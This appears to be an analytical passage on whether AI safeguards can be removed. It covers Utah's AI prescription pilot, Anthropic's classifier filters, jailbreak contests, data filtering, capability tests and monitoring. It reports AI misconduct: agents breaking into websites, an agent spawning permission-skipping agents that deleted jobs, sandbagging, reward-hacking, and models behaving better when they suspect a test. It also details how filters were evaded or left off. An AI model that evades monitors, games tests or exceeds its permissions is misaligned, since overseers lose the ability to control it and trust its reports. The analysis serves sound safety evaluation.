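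Doctronic's first stage provided even weaker evidence than its total of 250 suggests, because the cases were spread over so many drugs. If blood thinners made up 2% of renewals, the first 250 would include about five. Five correct decisions are compatible with an error rate of up to 45%. The state later improved the rule by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of medications before that group can advance, which lowers the limit on the error rate to 1.2% for each group. But if the groups follow the drug classes in the agreement, the blood thinner apixaban is in the same group as aspirin, and most of that group's 250 prescriptions could be for aspirin.

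### The first five months of renewals

Doctronic's evidence before launch came from urgent care rather than prescription renewals. Its own scientists had compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations and found that the leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine, said that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the program began. But a physician still approved everything at the start, so the state could collect those data at little risk. Their absence therefore matters more for the next stage than for the launch.

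Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed those cases, which brought the share of recommended renewals approved by at least one physician to 97%.

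For every 1,000 requests, the AI would have renewed 720. The first physician would have held back about 65 of these, and neither physician would have approved about 22. Both agreement rates fall short of the 98% that Legion has to reach. In *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, the State of Utah replies that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. If so, human doctors may not be able to reach 98% either. But the 97% figure is generous, because the second physician reviewed only the cases the first had not approved. A fair comparison would also send some of the approved cases for a second opinion.

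The disagreements so far seem mild. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and the disagreements it reported ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential weaknesses, but the office considered them unlikely to harm typical users.

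These records are much better evidence for removal than the log of a robot trained behind a filter, because they contain the AI's decision before the physician changed it. But a physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may go along with it, a tendency called automation bias. The physician also judges each case from the history that the AI collected. If the AI never asks about signs of bleeding, both may approve a dangerous renewal, and the record will show agreement. IDx-DR's trial avoided this kind of common-cause failure by giving the specialists their own, better images.

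Access to patients' health records would give the physician a separate source of information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require this access, and the state has since listed better record requirements among its improvements.

The results also give the company a reason to loosen a second safeguard, the AI's referral of doubtful cases to physicians. Physicians considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients, but it would also make the earlier agreement rates less relevant, because the newly approved cases would be ones the AI had previously treated as doubtful. The Doctronic agreement provides for regular updates but has no equivalent of a change control plan to determine which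 updates need new evidence. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has warned of this kind of "scope creep".

### Doctors' objections and the state's replies

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Inquirer that he often finds a patient's condition has changed after six months.

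The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician still reviewed every renewal, that the AI asks about side effects, interactions and changes in health, and that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals. The physician's review is a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it does not answer the board's worry about later stages. The state has since set up a working group with the board and removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. In August 2026 the pilot was still in its first stage.

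The American College of Physicians (2026) objects that agreement between an AI and its reviewers does not by itself show that the AI is safe to use alone. It wants independent, peer-reviewed studies before any physician stops reviewing the AI's decisions. These studies should check whether the AI misses clinically important problems, not only whether it reaches the same answer as a doctor. The state has begun an independent evaluation. Waiting for the results would have little downside, because patients can keep using the service while physicians approve the renewals.

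Supporters reply that delay also harms people. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, says that 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US result from patients not taking their medicines, and that difficulty getting prescriptions causes about 30% of the problem. If an AI removed much of that difficulty, it could do more good than harm even if it renewed some prescriptions wrongly. But after three months the state had no robust evidence of benefit, and a round-the-clock service may provide most of the benefit even if a physician still checks the renewals. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, attributes the resistance to doctors' fears for their income, but those fears don't affect whether the evidence is good enough.

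It is also unclear whether state approval is enough. Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and law professor Sara Gerke asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed FDA review before the pilot began. Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and its executives would not tell the Inquirer whether they had sought FDA permission. The FDA said in July 2026 that it had not authorised any AI chatbots. IDx-DR had to meet preset targets in a trial before it could work without a doctor, while Doctronic could start treating patients under an agreement whose benchmarks had no numbers.

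## Whether training can replace the filters on a language model

Nobody can review every answer from a popular language model before the user sees it, so the safeguard that acts in time is usually a classifier filter. Developers also try to make the model itself safe by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, training it to refuse, and testing what it can do and how it behaves. If any of these measures were good enough, developers could remove the filter, save its running costs and stop blocking harmless questions.

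### What a classifier filter adds

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company builds them. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should allow and block. A language model then generates many example conversations of both kinds, and the developers train classifiers to tell them apart. One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The published versions block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

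In the main automated test, researchers ran thousands of jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of the attacks succeeded with refusal training alone, and 4.4% with the classifiers added. The classifiers increased compute by 23.7%. They also raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

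Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributes. They sampled prompts that people had written in a paid contest to break an early prototype, and ran them with different layers switched on.

| Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No safety training and no filter | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

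This comparison is the closest language-model equivalent to the robot tests with the filter on and off. Removing both classifiers made attacks 28 times as likely to succeed, and removing the refusal training as well made little further difference. The sample is somewhat unfair to refusal training, because the contestants knew they had to get past the model and were already disguising their requests. The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version stopped even more of these attacks while wrongly refusing about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, though the contestants had not been able to attack that version.

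The filters now need much less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack gets answers to more than five of eight test questions and each of those answers is at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
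|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production version starts with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its text. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the two together use roughly 1% as much computing as the model itself.

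The saving is clear, but the gain in security is less certain. If the production version were no more secure than the previous generation, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The contests also missed some vulnerabilities. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme broke the third system in the table with attacks that worked across the whole set of questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

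Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, the wrong refusals fall mostly on people whose work resembles what the filter is meant to catch. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a more precise classifier later cut these diversions by about 85%. An average over all users does not show the effect on the students and doctors whose questions were diverted before then, and that effect is the strongest reason to ask whether training could replace the filter.

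### When somebody searches for the failing input

A language model's failure rate is an average over some mix of inputs, but an attacker chooses which inputs to send, so a low rate doesn't show that the model will withstand an attack. A padlock with 10,000 combinations has the same weakness. It withstands 99.99% of random guesses but gives no protection against somebody who knows the combination, and that person can post it online.

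Suppose a filter lets through 4.4% of attacks and each new attack is an independent draw. Someone who tries 16 different attacks has a 51% chance that at least one works, and after 50 the chance is 89%. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures could be off in either direction. Similar attacks tend to fail together, which lowers the chance of a success, but attackers also learn from each failure, which raises it. Once an attack succeeds, it works nearly every time for anyone who copies it, until the developer fixes the flaw.

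Anthropic saw this happen in February 2025, when it invited the public to break a demonstration version of its filter. For five days, nobody got through all eight levels. Four people did on the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. By then, 339 people had held more than 300,000 chats. A report covering only the first five days would have described the system as unbeaten.

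The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told the contestants which answers were good enough, while a real attacker without expert knowledge would struggle to tell. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have watched for people who kept triggering the filter and retrained its classifiers. Filters have an advantage over training because they can be repaired quickly, while changing what a model has learned means training and testing the model again.

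The rule of three therefore doesn't help here, because it assumes that inputs in deployment come from the same mix as inputs in the test. Even 300,000 failure-free trials are no evidence about an input that none of them included. A better measure of security against attackers is how long skilled people take to find an attack that works. For the previous generation of the filter, testers found four attacks that worked on every test question, after an average of 27 hours each. For the second system in the table, they found only one such attack, and it took 100 hours. These figures come from only five attacks and rely on testers' reports of their own time. Automated search could also make human hours a poor measure of how hard an attack is to find.

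The people searching are real. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some involving biological misuse and weapons development.

Attackers also search for inputs that get past refusal training, which is the only defense left against them once the filter is removed. With both in place, a single input has to get past both, and the disguise this requires can ruin the model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such disguises on a benchmark of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who beats the filter may therefore get a worse assistant than ordinary customers do. But the gap between the two disguises suggests that a better one would lower the score even less, as Cunningham and colleagues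 warn.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model that never learned how to make a weapon cannot reveal how, however cleverly someone asks. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, after removing material related to biological threats from the training data of some. The models trained on the filtered data learned much less about the subject and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

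The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of texts). The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, roughly the length of 2,500 books. Their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models whose developers had added protection after the main training. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

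A determined attacker could readily get the computing power to retrain the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 12 billion billion operations here, which a single modern data-centre chip can finish in less than a day. It would be harder to collect that much relevant text and judge whether the retrained model's answers are correct. These tasks would stop many people, but probably not a well-funded laboratory.

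Filtering dangerous material out of the training data fails when that material appears in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models could still use it there, for example after a search tool had retrieved it. Most commercial models can now search the web and read long documents, so anyone who finds the right paper can supply what the training data left out. A classifier filter also reads the conversation and can flag the material.

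It is also unclear how far the result extends to much larger models. A model with 6.9 billion parameters is small by current standards, and a stronger one might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary chemistry and biology left in its training data. Another limitation is that the experiment measured proxy knowledge of biological threats, which is a good indicator of what a model has absorbed but does not establish whether it could help somebody complete a project.

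Filtering data has another drawback that a classifier avoids, because much of the dangerous material is also useful. According to Anthropic's page on Fable 5, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen. If a developer removes such material from the training data, no user can get it back, not even a vaccine researcher whose identity the company has checked. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and describes Fable 5 as the form for general use, with extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. To offer both forms with data filtering, the company would have had to train two models.

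Data filtering can therefore replace a classifier only for a small model that runs without search tools and whose users do not already have the dangerous documents. For a hosted frontier model, it can at most supplement the classifier.

### Tests that find no dangerous capability

Developers can also argue that a model needs no filter because it is not capable enough to be dangerous. If this is true, it is the strongest of the arguments from training-time evidence, because an attacker cannot extract an ability the model lacks with any jailbreak, including those nobody has invented yet.

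The simplest tests are sets of exam questions. In more informative tests, the model does realistic work, such as planning an experiment or finding the error in one, and is compared with experts. In an uplift trial, one group of people attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it without. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment, Anthropic relies mainly on realistic tasks, uplift trials, comparisons with experts and experts' impressions.

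An uplift trial can give a reassuring average that hides the cases that matter. Thezvi mentions a study of 2025 models with an uplift of 1.42 times. He is not much worried by an uplift of that size, but he is worried by a model that lets people do something they could not otherwise have done at all. The same average could mean that everybody works 42% faster, which hardly changes the danger, or that most people gain nothing while a few go from certain failure to success, which changes it a great deal.

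#### Elicitation

All these tests depend on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. A refusal lowers a score just as ignorance does, so testers need a version of the model without refusal training, along with good instructions, suitable tools and enough attempts. The two disguises that cut Claude Opus 4's science score were attacks, but they also show how much a score depends on presentation. A tester who saw only the 32.3% score would have badly underestimated a model that could score 74.2%.

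Repeated attempts also matter. If a model fails a task 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be about 15% by the rule of three, and ten attempts at that rate would give someone an 80% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help only someone who can recognise the correct answer, and Sharma and colleagues point out that people without training usually can't. This is a fair reason to worry less about a model that succeeds occasionally than about one that succeeds reliably.

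A test can only show the minimum a model is able to do, but an argument for removing the filter has to establish the maximum. Somebody may later find a better way to prompt the model or connect it to better tools, and it will then do more than the developer inferred from the test. A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company's April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, treats sandbagging as a risk that has to be examined separately.

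#### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score so well that its scores no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. A tester can use a low score on a hard test as evidence that a filter is unnecessary, but lacks that evidence when the model scores almost perfectly, even if the model is harmless.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not shown through weapons-related tests that the model was dangerous, but it could no longer rule that out. It switched on stronger protections, which it calls a precaution prompted by the model's improving results. By 2026, its tests provided evidence of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help, so it would be wrong to argue that this model is safe because it lacks such capabilities.

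The same thing has happened to tests of whether models can automate AI research. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It found that most of the tests of autonomy were saturated and that Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, which METR considered inadequate support. Staff who use a model every day know a lot about it, but a survey of 16 people employed by the company that wants to release the model is a poor substitute for measuring what it can do.

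In August Anthropic was less confident. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". By then Anthropic had built a new test from research problems its staff had already solved, leaving out those that Mythos Preview could do reliably. Thezvi reports that the company's strongest internal model diagnosed 62.8% of them, and that Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. The new test can measure progress again, but the 85% threshold is a judgement, and the next models may saturate this test too.

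METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had extensive access to internal data and still could not settle whether they had, so a score near such a threshold is a poor reason to remove a safeguard.

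Evidence of incapacity also goes out of date, because it applies only to the model and tools that were tested, and the next model will probably be more capable. A developer who leaves out a filter on these grounds has to repeat the tests for every release and be ready to add the filter when the results no longer clearly show incapacity.

### Training and tests for good behaviour

A capable model can still be safe if it has no harmful goals, or at least reliably does no harm. Whether training has achieved this matters for refusals, and even more for the monitors that check a model's actions when it works as an agent, writing code or operating a company's systems.

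The April assessment of Mythos Preview shows how a developer makes the argument. Anthropic asks how likely the model is to attempt something seriously harmful, and separately how likely the attempt is to succeed. For the first question it combines several kinds of evidence:

- Before training, the company checked the model's practice tasks for any that rewarded cheating or the pursuit of power.
- It monitored the model's behaviour during training.
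- It tested the finished model for misconduct.
- Its earlier models had gone through months of heavy use without signs of a hidden, consistent harmful aim.
- It had deliberately trained misaligned models in experiments, and small changes to its normal methods had not readily produced subtle or consistent misalignment.

Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in each item. The check on practice tasks found and fixed many problems but missed some. The experiments used weaker models. Mythos Preview was also a bigger jump in ability than earlier releases, so experience with its predecessors was weaker evidence. A model hiding bad aims might also behave well for many months after release to avoid any risk of being caught. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for its earlier models, but accepted that if it did happen, good behavior would not be sufficient evidence of good aims.

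Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-behaved model so far, but that it carried more risk than any earlier model, though the risk was still very low. The model could do more and worked with less supervision, so each remaining fault could do more damage. Better behaviour in tests therefore justifies less monitoring only if behaviour improves faster than the model's capabilities grow.

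#### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a longer version of the argument in eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to plan or act without leaving signs that the company's checks would detect. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim, because if the models could not hide misconduct, finding none is good evidence that there was none.

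In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

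METR's agreement is a judgement about capability, so it stops applying as models improve, and it is almost no evidence that training has made the monitor unnecessary. The review was also fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

Thezvi also doubts the monitoring. He points out that Anthropic ran a test in which models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions and broke into real websites in three incidents, and that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This case weakens the argument that a developer would have noticed a problem.

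#### Models that recognise tests

Tests of a model's behaviour are useful only if the model would behave the same way outside them. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

The model might have behaved the same way in the other 96% of cases even if it hadn't suspected a test. But a tester who wants results free of this doubt can use only the remaining 4%, or 40 out of 1,000 tests. If the model behaved well in all 40, the rule of three would put its rate of misconduct below about 7.5%, which is far too weak a limit for an agent that carries out thousands of tasks a day. Those 40 are also not a random sample, since they are presumably the tests that least resemble a test of alignment.

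Other evidence suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can change its behaviour. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated much less when the task mentioned a benchmark. Anthropic has produced the effect deliberately. In an experiment Thezvi describes, the company trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward by any available means. On impossible coding tasks, this model cheated significantly less when the instructions presented the task as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that passing the test meant not cheating. The model showed no significant change before that training. So training can create a gap between tested and untested behaviour.

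Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of OpenAI's models showed that the gap does not always make the model look better. Developers can also look inside the network for signs that the model suspects a test, instead of relying on what it writes. But Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

A good score can mislead if the developer has trained the model towards that kind of test, even when the model does not recognise the test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company's training has improved a model's conduct or only its scores on published benchmarks. A developer could partly address this problem by having an independent group write new tests and keep them secret until the model is finished.

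### Misuse and the model's own conduct

Removing a filter against misuse requires different evidence from removing a monitor on the model's own conduct, because the two guard against different things, even if they run on similar software.

A company might use a language model to write code for its engineers, with a monitor that watches for actions such as deleting files outside the project. At first, the monitor only records alarms and doesn't stop anything. If there are no serious violations in 30,000 ordinary tasks, the rule of three implies that the rate of serious violations is probably below one in 10,000 tasks. This figure is meaningful because nobody was trying to make the model misbehave and the next 30,000 tasks will be much like the last.

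Now suppose the company also runs a classifier against biological weapons, and it flags none of 30 million ordinary conversations. The company learns almost nothing from this about the danger of removing the classifier, because perhaps none of those users wanted a weapon. Cunningham and colleagues ran their production classifier silently on a month of real traffic and could measure how many requests it would refuse, but evidence about attacks had to come from paid attackers.

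Before removing a filter against misuse, a developer would need to show either that skilled attackers with time, money and automated tools fail against the model alone, or that the model cannot help them even when somebody supplies the relevant documents. Knowing who the users are can replace part of this evidence. Discovering later that removing the filter was a mistake does little good, since nobody can take back an answer once a user has copied it.

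For a monitor on the model's own conduct, ordinary records are much stronger evidence, provided the model is not waiting for an unusual opportunity to misbehave. If it were, the model itself would be searching for the failing input, and its average record would be no more informative than the filter's. Anthropic's argument therefore relies heavily on evidence about covert capabilities. That evidence may become less reliable, since AISI reported in December that frontier models are increasingly able to solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

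Agents that read web pages and email blur the distinction. An outsider can hide instructions in a page, and the model may follow them while its owner is using it for an ordinary task. The company with 30,000 clean coding tasks could not rely on that record if its model started reading text from strangers.

### The case for relying on training

Training-based safety has an advantage over a filter because it stays with the weights when they are copied. A classifier runs on the developer's servers, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals a closed one, can run it without the classifier. Such a copy has only the safeguards built in by training. Filtering the training data is more durable than refusal training, which people who hold the weights can undo with comparatively little fine-tuning.

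Changing the server's configuration also can't add what a model never learned in training. A filter, however, protects only the traffic that passes through it, and a configuration error can leave it out for some users, which has happened more than once.

Training also covers a wider range of harmful requests. A classifier is built to detect the categories in its constitution, while a well-trained model can decline a harmful request that nobody thought to list. Ramnauth and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which safeguards with broader coverage tend to have weaker enforcement.

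The last advantage of training is that the good habits a model learns need no extra computing once training is over. This was a strong argument in early 2025, when the classifiers added nearly a quarter to the computing needed to run a model, but it is much weaker now that they add about 1%. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. Training also has a drawback for users, since models trained to be careful refuse harmless requests too.

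Probes also weaken the objection that a filter and a model trained by the same company will fail on the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, so each caught some attacks that the other missed. But a probe is still separate from the model it monitors. It reads the model's activations without changing them, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

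## Filters on language models that were switched off or loosened

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on conversations between its models and outside contractors, although nobody had decided that those users didn't need them. AI companies have also deliberately left filters off for models they considered too weak to be dangerous and for customers they trusted. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would relax ChatGPT's restrictions in most cases.

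### Eleven months without the weapons filters

AI companies pay people to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. Anthropic does some of this through outside vendors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), citing the company's August 2026 Risk Report, reports that about 50,000 contractors produced around 133 million exchanges with no biological classifier blocking anything. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

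The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. This was a common-cause failure, because one setting disabled both the filter and the means of noticing that it was off. The platforms had also lacked the filters since Anthropic first deployed the filters in May 2025, so there was no sudden drop in alarms to notice.

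Counting the filter's refusals could still have exposed the gap. Anthropic's later production filter wrongly refuses about one ordinary request in 2,000. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would produce more than 60,000 mistaken refusals, so a count of zero means the filter is almost certainly off. A company can also test every route daily with a message that should be blocked, and raise an alarm if an answer comes back. Thezvi asks for something similar for Anthropic's internal monitors, so that no one can turn them off without setting off a loud alarm.

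The vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic says many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker it worries about. According to a footnote in the report, such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026, for example in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

#### What the retrospective review found

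Anthropic still had transcripts, so it later used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every human turn from the period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Who produced the transcript | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | Not reported |
| Contractors doing deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
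| Others | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a few conversations covered material with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.

The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of this evidence. Thirty of the 378 were read and found clean, but at 95% confidence up to about 35 of the rest could still be bad. Red-teaming was also the job that Anthropic thought an attacker could have got. Even reading all 378 might not have revealed an attacker, because a good red-teamer writes what an attacker would write.

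The review also has no published miss rate. If Sonnet 5 caught 80% of harmful conversations, a contractor who had one such conversation would escape notice one time in five. A contractor who needed ten would escape about one time in ten million if the misses were independent, but they may not be, because someone with a good disguise could use it every time. The review is therefore much better at ruling out a long campaign than a single dangerous answer.

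Anthropic's conclusion relies on the difference between a few exchanges and repeated interaction over weeks. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says the company reasoned that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take the latter. Most of the contractors' conversations were short, but that doesn't rule out repeated contact over a long period. The 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people average 2,660 per person, or about eight a day for eleven months.

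Thezvi also disputes the premise, arguing that a group trying to build a weapon may be stuck on only one or two problems, in which case a single good answer could make a substantial difference. When Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards in 2025, it had already acknowledged that they gave less protection where a small amount of guidance would be enough, but it considered such threats less likely.

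Retrospective searches can easily miss relevant records, as another of the company's did. The scan that found the three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant records, and it missed a set of transcripts, as Anthropic (2026) later explained. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, and identified a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The biological review covered every human turn, so it was less likely to miss a whole set of records, but it also depended on a model to choose what people would read.

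At best, such a review supports the claim that probably nobody used the unfiltered models to work on a weapon. If the review had been perfect, the share of contractors who did so would be below about one in 17,000, by the rule of three. The filters could still be necessary, since the next 50,000 contractors might include somebody who took the job because the filters were off.

#### The changed rating

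In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk that individuals or small groups would use its models to obtain known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The gap was open at the time, but Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It has now retroactively raised the rating to low.

The change is reasonable even though the review found no harm. Anthropic had wrongly believed that its filters covered certain traffic, so its other beliefs about its safeguards deserve less confidence too. It says the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Thezvi considers this the right worry. If somebody told him they had beaten the classifiers, he would think it quite possible that they had found a route with no classifier on it.

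The August report describes other safeguards that were off without anyone knowing. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models. In another case, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

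Anthropic found the unmonitored agents because of the deleted jobs. A dangerous answer to a biology question leaves no such trace in the company's systems, so an operator cannot rely on damage there to discover that a weapons filter is missing. Outside scrutiny has also been limited. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues at METR covered only the report's section on misalignment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, could have requested an external review of the whole report but had not done so when the report was published.

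### Models that never had the filters

Anthropic uses weapons classifiers only on models under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter set of protections, which also includes paid searches for jailbreaks and controls against theft of the model. For models under ASL-2, it relies mainly on training them to refuse harmful requests and on channels for reporting vulnerabilities.

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, in October 2025 under ASL-2, without the stricter protections applied to the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. It based the decision not to fit a filter on tests of the model's capabilities, which it said had shown only limited risks of the model helping anyone produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

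Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report re-examined an omission of this kind. It assessed Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic called its most capable model with only the lighter protections (ASL-2), alongside Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model with the stricter ones. Both models were in wide commercial use. Opus 4.6 had extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry, and Sonnet 4 was noticeably weaker in the field. Anthropic left Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 and included it in the "very low but not negligible" rating.

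Reassessing a missing filter months after release is good practice, but the comparison with Opus 4.6 gives only limited support for leaving the filter off. A model can be weaker than the best one available and still be strong enough to help with a weapon. The risk depends on how far the model is from the level at which its help becomes dangerous, and no test measures that level precisely.

A model's size is an even poorer guide to whether it needs filtering. Anthropic advertised Haiku 4.5 as roughly matching Sonnet 4 at coding for a third of the price, only five months after Sonnet 4 came out. Coding skill doesn't imply knowledge of pathogens, but small models generally improve along with large ones, so a company cannot automatically exempt its smallest model from filtering. Attackers also use smaller models. The misuse described in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report involved Haiku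 and Sonnet models as well as Opus, although that doesn't mean the smaller models gave useful help with weapons.

Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the company accepts that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift, but judges that they do not meet the new definition. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a revision like this can also put a model below the threshold without any new evidence about the model.

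Developers usually leave a filter off a small model because of cost, a reason that was stronger in 2025 than it is now. A separate classifier needs about the same computing power whichever model it guards. If it adds 24% to the cost of running a large model, it would add 120% on a model that costs a fifth as much to run, which would defeat the purpose of a cheap model. Probes have since removed most of that problem, so a developer who is unsure about a capability test now has little reason to leave a filter off.

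The remaining argument for omitting a filter on Sonnet 4 is that it would prevent little harm, because somebody who gets an answer from Sonnet 4 could perhaps get a similar one from another company's model. Anthropic's reports distinguish this "marginal" risk, which its models add to what others already offer, from the risk the world would face if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. A low marginal risk can justify one company's decision, but every company can make the same argument by pointing to the others.

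### Exemptions for verified users

Anthropic offers the more heavily filtered Fable 5 to the public. According to ai.rud.is, the company offers Mythos 5 only by invitation through Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software. Mythos 5 may therefore fully answer a question that Fable 5 blocks. The two models have identical weights, so the justification for this difference has to come from evidence about the user, not from tests of the model.

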